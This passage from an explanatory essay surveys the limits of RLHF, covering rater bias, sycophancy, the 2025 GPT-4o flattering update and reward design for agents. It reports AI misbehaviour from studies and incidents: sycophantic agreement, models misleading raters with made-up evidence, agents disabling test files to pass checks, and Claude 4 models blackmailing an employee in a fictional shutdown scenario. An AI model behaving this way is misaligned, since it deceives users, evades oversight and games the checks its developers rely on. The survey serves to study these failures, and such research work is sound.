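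If he is right, more comparisons can only postpone the problem, but postponing it can be very useful. Anthropic and Meta each trained a series of successively better chatbots by collecting new comparisons between rounds of training, even though they had to end each round before the reward model became too unreliable.

The comparison with Go also fits some tasks better than others. The rules of Go determine who wins, regardless of what spectators think of the position. When a user asks for a joke, the real goal is close to writing something people like, so a reward model that predicts whether they will like it measures roughly the right thing. Code is more like Go, because a program can look right to a rater and still fail when it runs.

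Karpathy considered RLHF a net benefit, partly because raters can pick a good answer more easily than they can write one. He thought the missing piece was an objective reward for open-ended tasks such as summarising an article, which he said was possible in principle but would take creative thinking. Developers have since made reinforcement learning on checkable problems a regular part of training, but that doesn't supply an objective reward for jokes or summaries.

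### Tractable and fundamental problems

The most systematic account of the objections is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). It calls a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The survey lists 23 problems:

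| Part of the process | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

Most of the tractable problems with human feedback concern how companies choose raters, instruct them and check their work. Careless mistakes count as tractable because better working conditions and checking can reduce them. The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge difficult tasks and the possibility that a model will mislead them. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

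The list of fundamental problems also includes the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback. A fixed budget can buy many judgements of short conversations or fewer judgements of long ones, and every version of RLHF faces that choice. By this definition, the high price of good comparisons is a fundamental problem, even though more money would ease it.

Some of the problems that Casper and colleagues call tractable are still hard. They count the difficulty of evaluating reward models as tractable because developers can carry out thorough and expensive evaluations. They also count the weakness of policies against deliberate attacks as tractable, while acknowledging that nobody has managed to guarantee protection against realistic ones. They describe the distinction as soft. It separates problems that RLHF could solve from those it could not, but it doesn't rank them by how much they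 harm a chatbot, so it can't be used to identify the binding constraint.

One fundamental problem is that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. OpenAI reported that about half of its InstructGPT raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. Even with a more representative group, the usual reward model would still treat disagreement as noise. Casper and colleagues, citing work by Kirk and others, warn that the majority's preferences then prevail and that underrepresented groups may lose out. They consider this a limitation of AI alignment generally rather than of RLHF. In their 2018 programme, Leike and colleagues had deliberately set aside the question of whose preferences should count.

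### What ten times more raters would have fixed

If OpenAI had hired 400 raters for InstructGPT instead of 40, with the same skills and instructions, the most obvious gain would have been speed. At five minutes per comparison and 30 hours of work a week, 40 people would need about ten days to make 20,000 comparisons, while 400 would need less than a day. The raters could have judged each new version of the model almost as soon as it was ready, which Anthropic's controlled test suggests would have produced a better assistant. Training and checking 360 more people would have offset some of the gain.

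Ten times as many comparisons would also have reduced random error by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. This helps if raters are right more often than not. If most of them make the same mistake, extra raters make it worse. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the better answer, assuming that raters judge independently:

| Chance that one rater is right | Nine raters | 99 raters |
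|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 27% | 2% |

A reward model trained on many single judgements has the same problem, because it learns what most raters choose. The top row is probably the closest match for a typical customer request in 2022, but the bottom row could be closest for a long program with a hidden flaw, or a confident answer on a subject the raters don't know. The two sides disagree partly about how many tasks belong in each row, and that changes as models take on harder work.

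Some errors would remain even if every rater were honest and careful. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of answer is always worth 1 to the rater. Another kind is worth 10, but raters recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise consider it worthless. They therefore prefer the first kind 60% of the time, even though they value the second at 4 on average. With ten times more comparisons, the 60% would be measured more precisely, but the policy would still learn to give the less valuable answer. Fixing this would require raters to report how much better one answer is than another, which takes more effort and which people do inconsistently.

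More raters would not have settled disagreements about values either, because a larger sample only makes it more certain that the model will follow the majority's preferences. To serve everyone, a model would need information about which kind of user it was responding to.

Other limits that look fundamental depend on the budget. Having raters read whole novels would have cost Wu and colleagues over 50 times as much as their own method. Ten times more raters would have been too few, but 50 or 60 times more might have been enough, since people can judge a summary once they have read the book.

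OpenAI could also have spent the extra money on better raters. If ordinary raters are right 40% of the time on some medical question and a doctor is right 80% of the time, one doctor's judgement is worth more than 99 of theirs. Hiring better raters works as long as somebody knows the answer, but Leike pointed out in his 2024 talk that there will eventually be nobody left to hire who can give better labels.

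He hoped that AI assistance would help at that point. OpenAI had already trained models to point out flaws in code, and these models caught more deliberately inserted bugs than ChatGPT. But when people used the models' criticisms to decide whether a program was correct, their accuracy improved so little that the difference could have been due to chance.

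## 2023 to 2025: what raters rewarded by mistake

Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. From 2023, researchers looked for mistakes that many raters share and found several, including a preference for answers that agree with the user. In April 2025, a similar preference made an update to ChatGPT too agreeable.

### Noise and bias

Raters' errors can be noise, which varies at random from one judgement to the next, or bias, which leans the same way in most judgements. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for comments on a weak poem, and one answer points out its weaknesses while the other praises it. If raters cared only about usefulness, the honest answer would score 0.5 higher, and under the Bradley-Terry formula 62% of them would pick it. If a fifth of the raters instead chose at random, its share would fall to 60%, which is still enough for it to win with enough comparisons.

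Suppose every rater works carefully, but praise is pleasant to read and adds 0.8 to an answer's score. If the answer with praise leads by 0.3, 57% of raters pick it. Judged on usefulness alone, it would trail by 0.5, and only 38% would pick it. More comparisons would measure the 57% more exactly, but they wouldn't remove the effect of praise.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. If the model initially gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty praises the poem 95% of the time. Without the extra 0.8, the same training would produce the honest answer 99% of the time. So training can make the model reliably give the answer that a majority prefers, whether that majority is biased or is a noisy one for the better answer.

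Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let s be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. When optimisation is weak,

change in s ≈ s × (1 − s) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

Whether training makes the model agree with the false belief more or less often depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. The size of the change also depends on s, because a model that almost never agrees gives training little to amplify. With the gap of 0.3 and β at 0.1, a model that agreed once in 1,000 answers would agree only 2% of the time after training. Under stronger optimisation the averages can mislead, since a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest. Shapira and colleagues found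 that reward gaps were common in practice and changed the policy's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

### Longer answers

OpenAI's raters had already preferred long summaries in 2020. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three public datasets, sorted the answers from before and after PPO into groups of similar length, and compared rewards within each group. If PPO had improved the content, rewards should have risen within each group.

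They also replaced the reward model with a formula that knew nothing about content and gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length, longer than the SFT model's usual answers. Language models standing in for human judges then compared the results with the SFT model's answers:

| Source of the preferences | Average tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Wins with the reward model | Wins with the length formula |
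|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (WebGPT) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Votes on Stack Exchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Automatically generated (RLCD) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length formula wrote only 118 tokens on average. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, these averaged 141 tokens but won 48% of the time. The team suspects that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it lengthened them by adding description.

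The raters were only partly to blame, because the reward model exaggerated their slight preference for longer answers. In the WebGPT data, they picked the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, which may be reasonable, since longer answers often contain more information. But the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model had learned little from most pairs, and made its most confident predictions on a small set of easy ones where raters had usually picked the longer answer.

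The team tried to remove the length bias by dropping comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model then predicted only 52.6% of choices, barely better than guessing. The correlation hardly changed on the third dataset. A developer can therefore repair some length bias by selecting data or training the reward model differently, but not by buying more comparisons with the same bias.

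### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback.

In one test, the user asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a mathematics problem, and sometimes added a remark such as "I really like the argument." The assistants gave warmer comments when the user said they liked the text and harsher ones when the user said they disliked it. One argument correctly explained why the sun looks white from space. Claude 2 called it a strong scientific argument when the user said they liked it, but said it rested on a flawed premise when the user said they disliked it.

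The assistants also gave up correct answers. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user doubted this, it apologised and switched to India. Across several sets of questions, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time when the user asked whether it was sure. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user said they were really not sure. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

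To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers went back to 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected in 2022. GPT-4 noted which reply in each pair was more truthful, more empathetic, better written and so on, for 23 qualities. The team then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is 1 if reply A has more of a quality, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and each w measures how much that quality matters. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

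Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of a rater's choice. The effect was small, since no single quality changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. But if raters choose the agreeing reply in 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.24 higher, and strong optimisation for that reward can train a chatbot to agree habitually.

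Sharma and colleagues then tested directly whether a reward model would score flattery above truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive replies agreeing with each one. They made the test hard by generating 4,096 of these replies per misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored the flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but for the most difficult misconceptions the flattering reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

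Human raters behaved similarly. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of replies without access to the internet. They tended to choose the reply that corrected the misconception and explained why, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were comparing two convincing arguments they couldn't check, and because they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, the replies weren't flattering them. Pooling more judgements would therefore help with the easier misconceptions, but perhaps not with the hardest.

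Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased comments and repetition of users' mistakes became more common. But using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model made some kinds of sycophancy rarer. The models were sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF cannot be the only cause.

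*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of open models from the base model to the released version. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained version. This suggests that post-training causes the tendency, but it doesn't show whether raters' comparisons are responsible, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning.

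### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Leike had expected models to learn to fool their raters at some point. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks that have known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

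The team recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer. It also recruited 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers or programs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the team trained one policy with a reward model built for that task and another with a general model of chat users' preferences. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

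| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while true accuracy barely increased. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the errors were.

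Judges earned more for correct decisions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence, including quotations with statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. One passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's attempt passed 58.3%, but the judges could more easily see that it was wrong.

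Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions had become impossible to answer. The reward models were never given the passages. As a result, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models, unable to recognise correct answers, could reward only persuasiveness.

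The critics repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and a newer policy model that could reason before answering, and gave both the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would get. When the critics kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the text accounted for most of the improvement.

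Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was deliberate, because real raters often can't check everything either. That fairly describes some rating work, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice, and a competent developer would avoid training a model on questions it cannot answer. The critics did not repeat the human judging, and they barely tested the programming task, where the missing information affected only about a third of the problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hurried people can accept more wrong answers after a model is trained against a poorly informed judge, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

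### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The updated chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

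A small change in how the signals are weighted can change which answer training favors. In the poem example, suppose the honest answer scores 0.5 higher than praise on the main signal, and praise scores 0.8 higher on the thumbs signal. If the developer multiplies the thumbs signal by 0.6 before adding it, the honest answer still leads by 0.02. With a multiplier of 0.7, praise leads by 0.06, and training pushes the policy toward praise.

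Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

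By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

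This case shows more clearly than any of the experiments that plentiful judgements can still be poor ones. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI could collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real conversations for almost nothing. More ratings would not have helped, because people sometimes press thumbs-up for an answer that pleases them rather than one that serves them well. The same bias affected the trial with users, so its results looked good despite the fault introduced in training.

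The lesson may not apply directly to paid raters, for two reasons. Users were judging replies to their own messages, while a rater with instructions can be less swayed by flattery aimed at someone else. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How much better judging can repair

Many of these faults came from asking people the wrong question or giving them too little information, and developers can change both. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. On the hardest misconceptions, they then had reward models choose among 4,096 replies from a model told to flatter. The ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. Even a perfect judge would have picked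 one about 25% of the time, because for some misconceptions no reply was truthful. Human raters can follow new instructions too, and by 2026 OpenAI was telling its contractors to mark flattery down.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, which requires someone to know which beliefs are false. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops such agreement from becoming more common than it was before training, so that the rest of the policy stays as close as possible to what RLHF would have produced.

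More time would help with some tasks. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the correct answers for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could judge these questions well when they had enough time. The passages average about 3,750 words (5,000 tokens) and take about 15 minutes to read. At $30 an hour, a three-minute judgement costs $1.50 and a 20-minute one costs $10. A company can reduce bias here by paying more for each judgement, but that brings back the problem of supply. Experts cost even more, and the AI assistance that OpenAI had tried on programs barely improved people's judgements.

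These repairs had not removed sycophancy from the chatbots tested in a study published in *Science* in March 2026. According to *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the study, Stanford researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. People who answered such requests approved of what the writer had done 39% of the time, and the models approved 49 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also used about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum. Most commenters on each story had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of the stories.

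The study also included an experiment on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, they were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Approval of this kind would be a poor training signal, even if it were collected from many more people.

It is harder to say whether newer models are better. Gubailovsky's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes another Stanford study, which tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never invented references, but agreeing with users was one of three weaknesses that had grown. However, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*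 (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers measure sycophancy in five different ways and do not check whether people would see the answers as sycophantic. A model that gives up a correct answer under pressure may behave differently when someone asks whether they were wrong to shout at a friend, so one score cannot show whether flattery in general is getting worse.

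## 2024 to 2026: what changed when models became agents

In 2022, raters judged replies they could read in a few minutes. From 2024, developers relied more on tasks whose results a program could check, and they increasingly trained models as agents, which use tools over many steps to finish a task. Automatic checks replaced part of the raters' work, but the remaining human judgements became slower and more expensive because agents' runs were long. Safety training on conversations also did not always carry over to agents.

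### Rewards from an automatic check

A confident wrong answer can fool a rater, but it can't fool a program that compares it with the right one. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such checks. They kept the usual objective and put a check in place of the reward model:

objective = average result of the check − β × KL(policy, reference)

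A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and a wrong one 0. The team used about 30,000 prompts: school mathematics problems, competition problems, and requests with a condition that a program can test, such as a word limit.

This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6, and the 405-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems rose from 59.9 to 67.3. But the smaller model's average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Adding a reward model's scores to the check made the results noisier, and weakening the KL penalty usually lowered the average. Even an accurate check can therefore lead to overoptimisation, because it covers only part of what users want.

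*DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes R1-Zero, a model trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no written demonstrations. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required format. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning, but the model's answers grew longer during training as it learned to check and revise its work.

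DeepSeek replaced PPO with a simpler algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value function. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the program compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

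R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers. Having people judge them all would have taken 444,000 hours and cost $13 million, at the five minutes and $2.50 per comparison assumed earlier. DeepSeek puts the cost of the computing at $202,000. Automatic checks therefore made it cheap to give feedback on every attempt.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. It concluded that better reasoning depended on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than on "large-scale human annotation". R1-Zero was still not entirely independent of human feedback, because its base model had learned from web pages that included many answers by OpenAI's models, which human comparisons had probably helped to train.

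Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of the computing power used for training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as much computing power as GPT-3's pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the figure for R1-Zero at 3.75%, and reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The RLHF Book compares all 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero and its successor, R1, with the 2.8 million spent on the base model, or about 5%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to pretraining and reinforcement learning, and estimated that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total computing budget.

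### Where the checks run out

Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can compare a final number with the known answer, or run the code against tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct, although a program can check proofs written in a formal language. Outside these fields, a program can check simple features of a text, such as whether a letter of condolence has three paragraphs, but it cannot confirm that the letter will comfort the reader.

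R1-Zero was weak at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. To make R1 more pleasant to use, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples in that style, and people checked them. DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate the results before doing further reinforcement learning.

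In the last stage, DeepSeek brought back reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek's own V3 model, so this was AI feedback. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. With more training on these rewards, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests.

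The last stage raised R1's AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the score rose from 62.1 to 87.6. On ArenaHard, a similar test, it rose from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek had collected its training comparisons using ArenaHard's prompt format, which probably helped. The stage also included reasoning problems, so the preference rewards may not account for the whole improvement, although earlier training on reasoning problems had barely raised these scores.

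Some checks are reliable but slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took a long time. R1 fixed 49.2% of a standard set of real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for V3. This improvement was much smaller than the one in mathematics.

### Practice environments for agents

Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes a current system as a model, its tools and a "harness", the program around the model. When the model writes a request to run a command or search the web, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A run might involve two requests or several thousand.

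Training on mathematics needs only questions and a way to check the answers. An agent also needs an environment to practise in, with files, working software and tests of the result. Lambert calls these environments the bottleneck in reinforcement learning for agents. TMax, an open project he worked on, generated about 14,600 of them, with tasks ranging from a single command to 60 steps. In one training run for a 9-billion-parameter model, the sandboxes alone (isolated computers where the agent can't damage anything outside) cost about $3,150.

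Kimi K3's developers created more than 51 million sandboxes while training the Chinese model, released in July 2026, some with imitations of Gmail and Slack. Their report has one sentence on the learning algorithm and about seven pages on environments and sandboxes. This suggests that logistics still took up much of developers' effort, although they now needed realistic places for models to practise as well as human choices. Method also mattered, since TMax's training often collapsed after about 300 steps until the team corrected a numerical mismatch between the software that generated the runs and the software that trained the model on them.

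### What it costs to compare two runs

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records in a database. To compare two attempts properly, a rater has to read the commands, inspect the database before and after, and work out whether each merge was right. If that takes two hours, the earlier budget for 100,000 comparisons changes as follows:

| | Two chat replies | Two agent runs |
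|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Total hours | 8,333 | 200,000 |
| Wages at $30 an hour | $250,000 | $6 million |
| Time for 40 people working 30 hours a week | 7 weeks | 167 weeks |

At $100 an hour, specialists would cost $20 million in wages. A team of 40 would need more than three years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. But the number of hours is a logistical problem, because a large company could hire more people. The ten thousand contractors in OpenAI's 2026 projects, each working ten hours a week, could finish in two weeks if enough of them could understand the work.

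A rater's choice between two runs also does little to identify which step mattered. One run may be better because of a single early decision, but the rater compares whole runs. Each choice provides at most as much information as one yes-or-no answer, and finding one bad step among a hundred takes at least seven such answers, even if none is mistaken. Raters could instead mark individual steps, which would provide more information but take longer, and the effect of an early step may not be clear until much later in the run.

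Automatic checks have the same weakness. Lambert describes training in which the model gets one reward after writing 100,000 to a million tokens. But a program can check many attempts at the same task, so the model gradually learns to take the steps that tend to lead to success more often. At $60 per comparison, few developers could afford to have people judge that many attempts.

### Hidden effects and tests that a model can game

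Suppose one agent deletes the records of 40 real customers during a merge, then writes a tidy report that doesn't mention it. A rater who reads only the report may prefer that run. The rater would probably find the mistake if given a list of every change and another hour, so the obstacle is still money and organisation.

Raters will miss other effects however much time they have. An agent's code might contain a security flaw that nobody notices until an attacker uses it months later. If no rater can recognise the flaw, hiring more raters won't help.

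In November 2025 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He wrote that records of a model's work could be so long and complex that people benefited from another model's help in reading them. He attributed the difficulty at that time mostly to volume, because the model was "doing a lot of stuff" but people could still understand each part.

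Replacing the rater with a test also lets a model learn to pass the test without doing the task. TMax's agents replaced test files with ones that did nothing. GLM-5, while learning to make slides of a fixed shape, hid the text that didn't fit. Suppose 3 of 16 attempts solve a task honestly and a fourth passes by disabling the tests. GRPO gives all four an advantage of 1.73. If the task is too hard for any honest attempt to succeed, a single cheating attempt gets 3.87, so training encourages cheating most strongly on the hardest tasks.

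Developers can close these loopholes once they find them. GLM-5's team repaired the software that displayed the slides. Nvidia deleted later versions of the code from its practice environments so its agents couldn't look up the official solution, and Kimi K3's developers kept some tests hidden from the model. Much of this is ordinary engineering that more staff could speed up. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and a more capable model can find loopholes the author missed. Extra staff can probably reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

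Lambert also lists the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case of reward hacking. OpenAI agents attacked the platform during a test of their hacking skills.

### Safety training that did not carry over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated an earlier failure at Anthropic. In one test, which used a fictional scenario, Claude handles a company's email and discovers that an employee is about to wipe Claude and is having an affair. Models in the Claude 4 family sometimes tried to blackmail him. Other tests gave Claude a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

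The researchers considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had used ordinary conversations without tools. They said this had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

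To reduce this misbehaviour, the team trained on similar scenarios. Claude generated them, and the team kept about 10,000 in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF was even less effective. The researchers think this model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

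The team then changed how it generated the examples. It added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed them again before training. In the resulting examples, the assistant was more likely to explain its ethical reasons:

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
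| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of scenarios, although it contained about a twenty-eighth as much text and looked much less like the test. In these conversations, the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, an engineer at a power grid asks how much automatic defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude declines to choose a limit, but suggests ways to respond faster while keeping people in charge of the riskiest decisions.

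The most important step in making the advice data was the last, in which Claude checked each answer against Anthropic's current constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The data contained only ordinary conversations without tools, so such conversations can improve an agent's behaviour if they cover the right questions and explain the reasons.

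Training models on scenarios like those in the test also made the test less informative. These models scored better on the test but did not improve on a separate set of automated audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on those audits.

Kutasov and colleagues also generated documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, and trained a base model on them before any safety training. After later training on ordinary conversations, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. In a related experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

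In the last experiment, the team took conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and added descriptions of tools the assistant could use. The tools were no help with the request, and the user's message stayed the same. Claude improved slightly but noticeably faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests when its training included these versions. The team had also made the background instructions more varied, so the tools may not account for the whole effect.

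These results suggest that Claude 4's problem came more from the narrow range of its training than from the amount. Anthropic did not test whether more chat comparisons would have helped, but the preference model's poor performance gives little reason to expect that they would. The repairs used text that language models wrote from human-written principles, and needed no new comparisons from raters. However, most of the experiments used small or mid-sized Claude models, and the researchers don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to game its rewards.

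The researchers also can't fully predict how these techniques will work in new settings. Hubinger had argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers need to get better at predicting when training will carry over well. He also wanted a model's good character to be stable enough to withstand any parts of a complex training process that work against it.

### Whether the hard part has begun

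Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, was hopeful about the same work. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looked solvable. He had been nervous earlier in 2025 because several models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning had lied or cheated on tests. By the end of the year, newer models did much better in automated audits, where one language model puts another in a difficult situation and a third judges the result. Leike considers these audits the best measure available, but very imperfect.

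He reports that blackmail and similar behaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's score alone is weak evidence of real progress. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the test, and that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Opus 4.5's score is better evidence, because it reached zero without training on those scenarios.

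Leike also says developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. Once people can't, he expects many current methods to stop working in the same way. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress. They do not know why, but suspect that reasoning doesn't help on the tasks for which they had correct labels.

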